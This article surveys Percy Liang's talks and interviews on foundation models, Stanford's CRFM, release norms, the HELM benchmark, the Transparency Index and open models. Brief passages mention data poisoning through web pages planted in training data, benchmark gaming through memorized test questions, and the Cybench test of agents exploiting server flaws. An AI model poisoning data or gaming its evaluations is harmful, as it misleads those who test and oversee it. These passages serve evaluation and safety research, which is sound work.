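# Percy Liang's talks and interviews on foundation models, transparency and open AI

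## 2021 and 2022: A new name, a new center and a call for shared release rules

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University and the director of its Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which he founded with colleagues in 2021. He helped coin the term "foundation model". In talks, podcasts and press interviews since then, he has argued that outsiders should be able to study, test and help shape the AI systems that a few companies build. He earned his bachelor's degree at MIT in 2004 and his doctorate at Berkeley in 2011, according to the *Percy Liang* page of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which houses CRFM. His early research was on semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary sentences into logical formulas that a computer can execute. His thesis showed that a program can learn to do this from questions and their answers, without anyone writing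 out the formulas. He also co-created SQuAD, a 2016 collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages that became a standard test of machine reading. He later helped show how easily one misleading extra sentence could make programs that scored well on it give wrong answers.

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and Anthropic's Claude. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's product or programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay secret. Liang reserves "open-source" for a model whose developer also releases the training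 code and full information about the data. Some of his joint work uses looser terms. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a post he wrote with Kapoor, Bommasani and others, calls a foundation model open if its weights are widely available.

### From GPT-3 to a research center

Liang was skeptical of these models at first. In the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode: Percy Liang* (2022), he told his Stanford colleague Chris Potts that he "kind of got dragged into this". BERT, the language model that Google introduced in 2018, had impressed him by raising scores on many benchmarks, but developers generally had to train it further on labeled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few examples of a task into the prompt and the model would continue the pattern, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI had trained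 GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, yet the model could answer questions, summarize, translate and reformat dates. That generality changed Liang's mind, and he told Potts that he "would not have started a center based on BERT".

The center grew out of what he called an "almost kind of a whimsical thought experiment". He had asked another colleague, Chris Ré, why Stanford shouldn't train its own GPT-3, and the idea soon reached Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and others at HAI. They concluded that a copy would be impressive but would leave out most of what a university could offer. Liang spent the spring of 2021 asking around campus to see who was interested. CRFM opened that August with a report of about 200 pages on the opportunities and risks of the new models, and by June 2022 more than 200 students, postdocs and faculty had joined.

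Liang did not expect Stanford to compete with OpenAI or Google on size. He thought models of perhaps 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, would be large enough for much of the research he had in mind. He saw the university's range of people as part of its advantage, and named the political philosopher Rob Reich, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Dan Ho and the biomedical researcher Russ Altman. Stanford also had nothing to sell, so it could evaluate the models, document where they were used and criticize them.

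In an interview for Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), published on launch day, Liang called the models "a double-edged sword". In his view, developers were building many applications on a handful of models that nobody fully understood. An improvement to one of those models would benefit everything built on it, but "everyone inherits" its biases too.

### The dispute over the name

The name drew criticism at once. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the center's launch workshop that the models were "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) disputed the suggestion that language models could be the foundation for AI research as a whole. He did not object to the method, and his own group had trained a general image model and then adapted it to detect objects in 2014. He held that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in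 a physical world, which a model trained on text has never done. He also thought that AI researchers habitually commit too heavily to the current paradigm, and that universities in particular should pursue a wider range of approaches.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the word "foundation", which ordinarily means something builders can rely on, as a programmer relies on an operating system to save a file. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. The Stanford researchers had conceded in their report that they did not fully understand the quality of the foundation, and Marcus and Davis asked why they used the word at all. They also quoted Mark Riedl of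 Georgia Tech, who called the branding a brilliant "PR stunt", and the linguist Emily Bender, who feared that the claims would crowd out other kinds of research.

CRFM replied in October 2021 with *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021), which explained that "large language model" was too narrow, since similar models already handled images, proteins and speech, and that "pretrained model" implied that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. The center had debated names for weeks and run a tournament among candidates, which included "platform model" and "pluripotent model". It chose "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky and is of little use until somebody builds on it. Bommasani and Liang denied that these models were the foundation of AI. They answered Malik's point about grounding by noting that some foundation models, such as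 CLIP, already learned from images paired with text. They added that the name should sharpen criticism, since a flaw in a foundation matters more than a flaw in a single application.

This answers Malik's strongest claim, which he suspected went beyond what Stanford meant. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about connotation. Bommasani and Liang wrote that the word conveys the gravity of building "durable, robust, and reliable bedrock", and reliability was what Marcus and Davis had found missing. Liang's later explanations also partly support Riedl's suspicion. He told VentureBeat (2022) that the technologies needed a name "to cover the importance" of them, and he told the data company Snorkel AI in an interview that "language model" had "undersold the potential".

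The critics' technical examples have held up less well than their point about the word. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database, but current models routinely do arithmetic and consult databases. Liang took the grounding objection seriously enough to borrow Malik's phrase for a Santa Fe Institute lecture, which Class Central lists as *Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?*

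### Who should decide what to release

By spring 2022, developers had very different policies on sharing their models with researchers. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered an API, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) focused on who decides how models are released and declined to say which of these policies was right.

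The call for shared release rules starts from the fact that each developer was setting its own policy, although the consequences reach far beyond the developer. A company that releases a dangerous model can harm people who had no say. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, because outside researchers can't examine it for problems and no single organization has the range of perspectives to foresee what might go wrong. Even a sensible decision is therefore flawed if one company makes it for everybody. On the CS224U Podcast, Liang called this flaw a "lack of legitimacy" and compared it to climate policy: "You can't have unilateral climate change decisions" on a planet that everyone shares. He wanted the community to work out norms jointly.

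The post proposed developing these norms through a foundation models review board. A developer would announce which models it could share and which research questions it thought most pressing. A researcher would respond with a two- or three-page proposal stating the goal, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. That access might mean an API, the weights, or the code, data and computing power to train a new model. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community could see whether it had gone against the board. Norms would build up from these decisions, much as case law does.

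Liang and colleagues called this democratizing AI, by which they meant governing it together, not giving everyone access. Reich, a co-author, was blunter at HAI's spring conference that year. VentureBeat quoted him as "suspicious of the idea of democratizing AI" if that meant giving powerful tools to people who might misuse them.

The weak point is enforcement, since the board could embarrass a developer but not stop one. A company that preferred to publish its weights for everyone had no need to apply. Yet the post's first reason for wanting norms was the danger of a single reckless actor, the case that voluntary norms handle worst. The climate comparison has the same weakness, because one country's emissions add only a little to a shared total, while one developer can put a model's weights online and nobody can recall them. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'*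 offered a partial answer in discussing Reich's case for professional norms. It cited the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human babies and then lost his job and went to prison. Biologists' norms had not prevented the act, but the article considered such norms a reasonable start that could give lawmakers time to act.

Within weeks, AI had a test case of its own. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model on more than three million threads from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, then used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the site without disclosing that they came from a bot. After the posts were up, Liang and Reich organized a public condemnation, which 360 people had signed by July 5, 2022. The signers accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but they condemned Kilcher's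 deployment.

### Safety standards without guarantees

In June 2022 three companies that sell language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued their own joint statement of best practices. They committed to prohibiting misuse, reducing unintended harm and involving the wider community. Liang questioned their representatives in a live audio discussion on Twitter Spaces, and noted with some regret that there was time for only one audience question. He told Potts that the statement was well-intentioned but short on detail, "just really an opening move", and that not much had happened since.

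As a next step, Liang wanted companies to commit to targets, as countries pledge to cut carbon emissions. He also wanted a threshold for deployment: "unless your model passes certain safety standards, you just cannot deploy it." He pointed out that such rules are normal in other industries.

In the same conversation, though, he doubted that anyone could make the models reliably safe. The main method then, as now, included fine-tuning on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang granted that this improved the models but found it "a little bit reactive". Developers correct one bad behavior and the model produces another, and because users can type anything, it was unclear how many corrections would be enough. After years of work on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, he was "very pessimistic"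 about completely robust guarantees. He raised a further concern, data poisoning, at a conference held by the investment firm Greylock, whose transcript Motamedi (2022) published that September in *Words into Action*. Anyone can put up a web page that ends up in a model's training data, and developers would struggle to notice.

Potts objected that people are easy to fool too. Liang thought this excuse came up too often. He said computers are already more reliable than humans in many ways, and "we should hold them to the bar of computers".

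These views are hard to reconcile with a pass mark. If no test can cover everything a model might do, passing shows only that the model can pass that test. Liang made this point himself, saying that companies would work on whichever ten benchmarks the standard contained, while other risks would go unmeasured until somebody amended the list. Potts asked who would be to blame if a model met every requirement and then did harm. Liang answered that a company selling a finished product is responsible for whatever is inside it, but that a company selling access to a model needs some kind of contract about what the model can and cannot do, with public benchmarks as its "nutrition label". He admitted that he had no great answer for the harms that the label would miss.

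Liang thought some uses were already safe enough. He had little worry about models like BERT working inside existing software, and he considered code assistants relatively safe as long as a programmer checked the output. He judged open-ended chatbots "definitely not ready for deployment at scale". When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, there was no agreed standard for judging it.

### Independence from industry

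Liang had told Potts that CRFM's independence was the one point that "can't really be negotiated". Potts was not so sure of his own independence, because the big technology companies often hired his students and funded his research, and he worried that this shaped what he was willing to say. He asked whether Liang had the same worry about the center.

Liang said that he did and, to make the question concrete, asked what a fully independent center would do differently. If it found a serious problem in a model, it could "make a huge ruckus". CRFM would instead act like security researchers, who tell a company about a flaw privately and go public only if the company does not fix it. Potts then posed a harder case, in which a company that has invested heavily in a model lets CRFM audit it in good faith. CRFM finds the model unsafe in a way that nobody can repair, and the company refuses to withdraw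 it. Liang replied that it "would be interesting when that comes up", and moved on to the fact that companies know far more than outsiders about the harms their products cause.

Liang was candid about this, but he left the test case unresolved. The security analogy also makes the center's position look slightly stronger than it was. Security researchers can often find flaws without the vendor's help, and many set a deadline for publication. CRFM would have needed the company's permission each time it wanted to look inside a closed model, and Liang mentioned no deadline. He thought the center could become an auditor one day, but it had no staff for the work. His own ties to industry also soon grew closer when he co-founded Together AI, which provides computing services for open models.

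### What became of the proposal

Nothing suggests that the review board ever began work. In his September 2022 interview with VentureBeat, Liang was still asking for the discussion to start. Whether developers could release their models at all was "a hot topic of contention", and his team was learning how companies built them by talking to the firms and "reading between the lines". He thought that most companies would be happy to share if everyone did, but that no one wanted to go first. A common rule might more plausibly solve that problem than the one in the May post, which was companies acting alone.

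Potts asked Liang where CRFM should be in 30 years. Liang was not certain it would still exist, and said he would be "very disappointed" if people were still having the same arguments about foundation models. He hoped that other universities would set up similar centers, that control would be decentralized, and that the world could avoid a future in which only a few developers build the most advanced models. Potts suggested that all this would require lobbyists in Washington. Liang said it might, and that a later director could send them, since it was not his "cup of tea".

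In June 2023 Stanford HAI (2023) answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. It recommended investing in public evaluations and in monitoring the supply chain of foundation models, and encouraging research on guardrails for open-source models. It did not recommend a board run by developers and researchers. That December Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief that Liang co-wrote, still described a field without a common release policy, in which Meta, Mistral, Together AI and others frequently released their models openly while their competitors did not.

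## 2022 to 2024: Transparency and public testing as conditions for governing AI

CRFM could not make companies agree on release rules, but it could test the models they sold and grade their disclosures without their agreement. Liang explained why both mattered in early 2023 on the technology podcast No Priors, where he called transparency "necessary but not sufficient" for settling any question of AI policy. If a developer announced that its model follows human values, Liang wanted to know which humans held those values, who had chosen them and by what right, and who would answer for the result. The public can't begin to discuss these questions without some idea of what data went into the model and what instructions the developer used to shape its behavior.

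He returned to the nutrition label comparison he had used with Potts and added the specification sheet for an electronic device. In his view, the maker of a product has some obligation to help people use it properly and to state its limits. The comparison fits his claim well in that a label doesn't restrict which foods a shop may sell, but it fits less well on verification. A laboratory can catch a false label by measuring the sugar in a cereal, while an outsider with API access can test how a closed model behaves but can't check the developer's claims about its training data.

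In *Transparency for Foundation Models*, an essay written for the AI newsletter The Batch about a year after ChatGPT's release, Liang said that for much of the 2010s researchers had published their papers, code and datasets by default. Now, he wrote, the public knew very little about the data behind GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, the working conditions of the people who created that data, or how customers used the models. "Without transparency, there is no accountability," he wrote, citing social media as a precedent. He compared the technology to a truck barreling toward an unknown destination, with transparency as the headlights, evaluation as the map, and a democratic way of choosing the models' values as the steering.

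Liang's claim about accountability is too strong. A court can hold a company liable for an injury even if the company has never publicly explained how it built its product, and can order it to hand over documents. The claim is more convincing for harms that no single person can prove, such as a slant in how a popular assistant answers political questions. Liang also offered much less on steering than on headlights and maps. He mentioned early work at OpenAI and Anthropic on more democratic ways of choosing values, and said that the integrity and legitimacy of the process were what mattered.

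### How HELM works

CRFM released HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in November 2022. Liang told No Priors that evaluating a language model is a bit like evaluating the internet, because people can use it for almost anything. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI Chat*, he told his colleague Russ Altman that researchers used to pick a task and build a system for it, but now they had the system first and had to find out what it could do. He was less interested in whether the models understood anything. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship program, he said it was better to treat them as tools and rigorously characterize their abilities, limits and risks.

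Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, began with a list of situations in which people might use a model. Each of these "scenarios" combines a task, a kind of text and a language, for example summarizing news articles in English. The team chose 42 scenarios and obtained access to 30 models from 12 organizations. It gave every model the same simple prompts, each with up to five worked examples, and measured seven things:

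- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model knows what it doesn't know
- robustness to changes such as typos
- fairness, for example across dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common in their original papers. HELM raised the coverage to 96%. Using the same prompts for every model mattered because details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. A company free to choose its own prompt could therefore report a much higher score. Standard prompts may still suit some models better than others, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged.

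The seven measures applied to the 16 core scenarios, and the team managed 98 of the 112 possible combinations. The other 26 scenarios were narrower tests of particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or disinformation. The first version covered only English. In interviews, Liang made the grid sound more complete than it was, telling Altman that the team had evaluated "the giant cross product" of models, scenarios and measures.

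CRFM published all the prompts and answers. Visitors to the website can go from a summary score to a single question and read the model's exact answer. This makes it possible to dispute a score, which is difficult when a company publishes only a percentage.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Calibration, another of the measures, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 100 medical questions and get 80 right. The first assigns 90% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 20, of which 8 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly at both levels. The second assigns 95% confidence to every answer, which is 15 points too high.

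Suppose a clinic sends every answer with less than 50% confidence to a doctor. With the first model, the doctor reviews 20 answers, 12 of them wrong, and the other 8 errors go unreviewed. With the second model, which is equally accurate, the doctor reviews no answers, so all 20 errors go unreviewed.

Liang told Altman that models are often confidently wrong, and that their misplaced confidence grows as they become more accurate. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), which he had signed a year earlier, was more careful. It said that the relationship between accuracy and calibration could change with how testers prompted the model. More accurate models were usually also more robust and fair, although some did much worse on those two measures in some scenarios. The most accurate model will therefore often be a reasonable choice, and the other measures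 help identify the exceptions.

Accuracy scores were sometimes misleading. People rated models' news summaries above the reference summaries that standard datasets treated as correct. Models trained on those datasets did well on automatic scoring, which rewards resemblance to the reference, but people preferred summaries from models that had seen only a few examples. Liang described a related problem in a keynote on benchmarks. According to HubSpot's *The Importance of Benchmarking Foundation Models*, he reported that only 74% of the citations from AI search engines such as Bing Chat and Perplexity supported the statements attached to them. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations.

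### Testing as a public good

HELM's results are what economists call a public good, because nobody can easily be shut out of them and one person's use leaves no less for others. They are free, come from people who did not build most of the models, and compare competitors under the same conditions. No single developer has much reason to pay for such a comparison, especially if it expects to do badly.

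However, the label is a reader's summary of Liang's position. In Snorkel AI's *Stanford professor discusses exciting advances in foundation model evaluation* (2024), Liang called HELM "a community resource", and in a podcast for the AI company Imbue he called academics a "neutral third party" in evaluation. He and his co-authors later used the phrase "public good", but for companies' sharing of information.

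HELM was cheap by industry standards. Queries to commercial models cost about $38,000, and running the open models took almost 20,000 GPU hours. The companies being tested helped pay for it. AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI donated credits, Google contributed money through a partnership with HAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft gave access to closed models. Liang had co-founded Together, which supplied the computing for the open models. The team could not test Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla because it had no access to them.

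These ties don't show that anyone skewed the results, and skeptics could check the published prompts for favoritism. Most of the models were already on sale, so, as Liang told Altman, companies "don't have a choice" about outsiders testing them. His neutral third party still needed a company's goodwill to test any model not on the market.

### Gaming and aging

Liang had warned Potts that companies would work toward whatever a standard measured, and on No Priors he conceded that developers can game benchmarks. If the test questions were in a model's training data, for instance, the model may have memorized the answers. Liang and colleagues admitted that they had a limited understanding of how often this had happened.

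HELM's openness makes gaming harder to prevent. Its prompts are public, so anyone can check the test, but developers of new models can also see the questions in advance. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the public would then have to trust whoever runs the test. In The Batch, Liang listed preventing gaming among the open research questions and offered no solution.

HELM also became outdated quickly. ChatGPT came out two weeks after HELM, and users were soon asking models for emails, essays and life advice. Most of HELM's original tests had multiple-choice or short answers. Liang told Altman that a history teacher, doctor or lawyer might need an hour to grade one long answer properly. He and his colleagues had tried using a model to grade answers in a project called AlpacaEval. He said this gave a useful signal, but the grading model might have its own biases.

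In early 2023 his team was adding models and scenarios to HELM every two weeks. By the Snorkel interview it was "trying frantically to keep up" with roughly one new model a week. The team by then planned to divide HELM into smaller collections for fields such as law, medicine and finance, and to build safety tests with the industry consortium MLCommons. Language coverage was another gap, and Gradient Dissent's *Shaping AI Benchmarks with Together AI Co-Founder Percy Liang* (2024) discussed the bias of AI applications toward English.

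Several of these extensions appeared. Stanford CRFM's *Blog Posts* page lists a Thai exam leaderboard and HELM Safety, both from autumn 2024, and Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Foundation Models* lists a medical benchmark from February 2025. A hospital will learn more from the medical version than from the original. But as HELM splits into more specialized tests, it offers less of the single map of the field that Liang promised in 2022. In August 2026, Snorkel AI was still reporting that most benchmarks are fixed datasets that nobody maintains and that quickly lose their value.

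### Grading the companies

HELM could show what a model did, but it revealed little about how a company had built the model or who was using it. Liang told Altman that his group had originally wanted to measure responsibility, which depends on how a company produces and deploys a model as well as on the model itself. But companies disclosed so little that the group realized it had "no idea what's going on", so it measured disclosure first.

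In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They judged each developer by its practices for one flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI. The indicators include the sources of the training data, the wages of the people who label it, and whether users can report a problem. A developer earned one point per indicator for disclosing the information, even if it was unflattering.

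The average score in October 2023 was 37. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta first, with 54 points for Llama 2, and Amazon last, with 12 for Titan Text. When Altman asked how the companies had reacted, Liang said the index had irritated them more than HELM had. He called the first edition a "pop quiz" and thought companies could easily earn many of the missing points, since better documentation also helps their customers. He hoped they would improve once the numbers "stare them in the face".

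Companies did become more transparent at first. For the second edition of the index, in May 2024, the researchers stopped relying on their own searches and asked companies to submit reports. They contacted 19 companies and 14 complied, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score rose to 58. Some of the rise came from the change in method, but the developers also disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures are the best evidence that public scoring can change what companies do.

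It did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December, reported an average of 40.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for 6 |

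The fall is partly due to changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. The team also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies average about 49.

Some of the decline was real, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which Liang co-wrote, notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that dislike their grades can stop cooperating, which seriously limits a method that depends on embarrassing them.

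### Does the Index reward the right disclosures?

In October 2023, within days of the Index's first edition, the researchers Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique on EleutherAI's blog. They argued that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They counted only 3 of the 100 points for releasing the weights and the training data, which researchers need to check a developer's claims. GPT-4 had scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

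Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from the open research collaboration BigScience. It had lost points for not reporting things that only a business could know, such as how its users were spread across market sectors. It had also lost points for information that was in its published paper. The critics scored it 85 themselves. They disclosed that they had an interest in the result, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

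In correspondence that the critics quoted, the Index team said that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned the point on five of those six. The critics also predicted that companies would hire staff to write a document for every item on the list, and compared some of the indicators to giving a gun maker credit for handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, added that nobody outside a closed developer can verify most of what it discloses.

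The critics were right about the weighting, and the count of GPT-4's points is hard to rebut. They were less persuasive when they dismissed the rest as corporate paperwork. A researcher who wants to reproduce a model needs the weights and data, but someone harmed by a chatbot may have more use for a complaints procedure. Liang had set out to serve both, and used "transparency" loosely to cover both needs. Lambert's point about verification weakens Liang's argument more, because a false statement about whose values a model follows could be worse than no statement.

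The 2025 revision partly addressed the critics' objections. CRFM raised the standard for several indicators so that companies had to disclose useful information, but it also gave more weight to company practices, which the critics already thought too prominent. IBM, which scored a record 95, was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to give auditors and other outsiders access to that data. The new edition also showed that downloadable weights are a poor guide to other kinds of disclosure, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released weights but finished in the bottom half.

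### From voluntary disclosure to law

Liang and his co-authors concluded in December 2025 that how much companies disclosed depended more on their own priorities than on any industry-wide incentive. They considered four areas that had stayed obscure across most of the industry "ripe for policy intervention": training data, computing power, how models are used and how they affect society.

Lawmakers have begun instead with safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New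 York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Both laws fit Liang's view that the public needs information before it can hold anyone to account. They also address the refusals that weakened the Index, because a developer can ignore a questionnaire from Stanford more easily than a legal duty. But the duties concern safety plans and accidents, so users would not learn from them who labeled the training data or who decided how an assistant should answer a contested moral question. Liang's argument on No Priors had started with those concerns.

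## 2023 to early 2025: The case for open models and for university research

The Transparency Index depended on what companies chose to disclose, and outsiders could verify little of it. Researchers with their own copy of a model can find out more by studying it directly. Over 2023 and 2024, Liang came to treat that kind of access as essential for both science and safety.

He had started from a milder position. At a generative AI summit in 2023, he sat on a panel about open and closed models with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Lessons from Percy Liang*, a collection of his remarks, quotes him calling the choice between the two "a false dichotomy". HubSpot's *Open vs. Closed Source AI*, a partly AI-written summary of the panel, credits him with the same point. He advised the audience of startup founders to build products so that they could change models later, and to test rigorously before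 doing so. He saw benefits in openness, but also competitive and safety reasons for keeping models closed.

By late 2024 Liang was speaking to researchers. A founder can swap a closed model for an open one if both answer customers equally well, but a scientist who wants to know why a model gives those answers can't treat the two as interchangeable. On science, then, Liang had taken up a different question rather than reversed his position, though his view of safety did change.

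### What each grade of access permits

Liang (2024), in *Open-Source and Science in the Era of Foundation Models*, a talk he gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley and at Princeton, argued that researchers can do deeper work as their access grows from an API to open weights to open source. He also gave the talk as a lecture in a Berkeley course. According to a listener's notes of the same title (ucb_agentic_ai, 2024), he began by saying that digital text on the internet made statistical language research possible in the 1990s, and that in the 2010s crowdsourcing made large labeled datasets possible and graphics chips did the same for deep learning.

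A researcher using an API is like a cognitive scientist, who can record how a subject responds but can't look inside the head. API access is enough for research on agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and let it take actions. In Cybench, a test from Liang's group, an agent gets a command line, a running server and the server's code, and has to find and exploit a weakness in the code. The results help measure the danger from attackers, and defenders can use the same agent to find flaws before releasing software. Another project, Smallville, put 25 simulated characters in a virtual town to see what social behavior would emerge. The drawback of an API is that companies retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

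Open weights let researchers examine a model's internals, much as a neuroscientist can examine individual cells. They also let people make new models from existing ones. Nvidia, for example, cut a model with 15 billion parameters down to versions with 8 billion and 4 billion, with little loss of performance.

Liang's most distinctive example was a test of whether one model derives from another. The test measures how similar the weights of two models, *A* and *B*, are. A high score proves little by itself, because nobody knows how similar two unrelated models would be. Ideally, the tester would retrain *A* many times from new random starting points and see how often the result was as close to *B* as the original. But that could cost millions of dollars, and the tester usually doesn't have the training recipe.

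The test gets around this with a symmetry. Inside a layer of a neural network, the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their connections changes the list of numbers but not the model's behavior. Training is as likely to produce one order as another, so shuffled copies of *A* can stand in for retrained ones. The tester then calculates

*p* = the probability that *s*(shuffled *A*, *B*) ≥ *s*(*A*, *B*).

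If the two models are independent, *A* should match *B* no better than shuffled copies of *A* do. If somebody made *B* by fine-tuning *A*, the units will still be in the same order, and *A* will match *B* better than the copies do. For independent models, the chance that *A* matches *B* better than all 999 shuffled copies is one in a thousand. The tester needs both sets of weights, which an API doesn't provide, but no training data.

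With open source, a researcher works as a computer scientist who can build the whole system and question every part of it. Liang's examples came from his own group. DoReMi used a small model to choose the mix of training data for a larger one, Sophia was a new training algorithm, and Backpack was a new architecture. Researchers can't run such experiments on a finished model, because each one changes how the model is made.

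These examples support a slightly different conclusion from Liang's, because his group did the work by training its own models, so the lack of a large open-source model had not stopped it. Open source does give researchers a shared, documented starting point, so they can change one thing and see what difference it makes, but they still have to pay for the training run. In his abstract, Liang names data, computing power and engineering as the key obstacle. tianpan.co's *Open-Source Foundation Models* (2025), a set of notes with the same outline as the lecture, adds the legal limits on republishing text taken from the web.

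### Why Liang doesn't call Llama open source

In *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, an autumn 2024 interview published by Air Street Press, Liang said that Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral were open-weight, not open-source. He thought people had become too easily satisfied with weights because most leading models were available only through an API.

Liang gave a practical reason and a scientific one. The practical one is that fine-tuning a model on new material can make it lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A developer with the original training data can mix some of it back in, but someone who has only the weights must guess what to add.

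The scientific reason is that models may have memorized test questions, a problem that had already affected HELM. Liang had co-written a study of 30 major language models, and only 9 came with enough information for outsiders to judge whether this had happened. He cited GPT-4, which had solved every pre-2021 problem in a sample from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of the newer ones.

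This second argument supports disclosure at least as strongly as it supports open source. A company could publish how much its training data overlaps with a test without releasing the data. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figure, though, and Liang's stricter standard would remove that need.

He blamed the secrecy on competition and fear of lawsuits such as the one *The New York Times* had brought against OpenAI. In a single year, website owners had also restricted 5% to 7% of the web data previously available for training, and 20% to 33% of the data from valuable sources such as news sites. He took some hope from Linux and Wikipedia, which had overtaken closed rivals, and from a new California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. He also listed about ten projects that released their code, weights and at least some of their data, including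 OLMo from the nonprofit AI2. According to the Berkeley notes, such models were then far weaker than the strongest open-weight and API models.

The distinction is still in use at Stanford. In August 2026 Liang's institute, Stanford HAI, published *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, which presents the views of his colleague James Landay.

### What universities can do that companies won't

Liang told No Priors that when he was a graduate student, computer vision and question answering didn't work, and it was academics' job to make them work. By 2023, he said, companies with enough data and computing power could "scale and blast through a lot of barriers". He told his students to work where academia had a competitive advantage. He thought that advantage was now in understanding models, since nobody could explain in any principled way how the training data, the architecture or the training objective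 produced a model's behavior.

He included social effects in this. CRFM had more than 30 faculty members from 10 departments, who were studying copyright, disinformation and medical uses. They were also studying what happens when the same model makes decisions about a person in many parts of life, so that its errors affect that person repeatedly.

Liang also suggested questioning the transformer, the architecture behind the leading language models. He hoped the field would move beyond it within ten years, because "scientifically there's no reason to believe that this is the one". His colleague Chris Ré had built alternatives that did not use attention, the transformer's core operation, and they were competitive at small sizes.

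Liang acknowledged that they might not stay competitive at large sizes. A university could afford to train a model with about 1 billion parameters, and his center, CRFM, was training some with 6 or 7 billion. At that scale, he said, "you can only make a hypothesis", because an advantage may vanish as models grow. CRFM and the company MosaicML had trained a model on biomedical articles that for a time held the best score on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but Google then beat it with a model about 200 times larger.

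On Imbue's podcast Generally Intelligent in May 2024, Liang distinguished small experiments meant to stay small from those designed to scale up. As successes of the second kind, he cited FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's central calculation, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences between answers. Industry adopted both. They are good evidence that universities still matter, but they do not fit well with his emphasis on understanding, since both are better ways of building models. Companies also ran the large-scale tests that showed how well the two methods worked.

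Liang's best example of work that companies would neglect was data attribution, or tracing a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. If this worked reliably, developers could pay the writers and artists whose work they used, and some of the lawsuits might go away. He had worked on a limited version about seven years earlier and admitted that he had no technical solution for today's models. Outsiders can't attempt data attribution on a model whose training data is secret, so it needs open source more clearly than most projects do.

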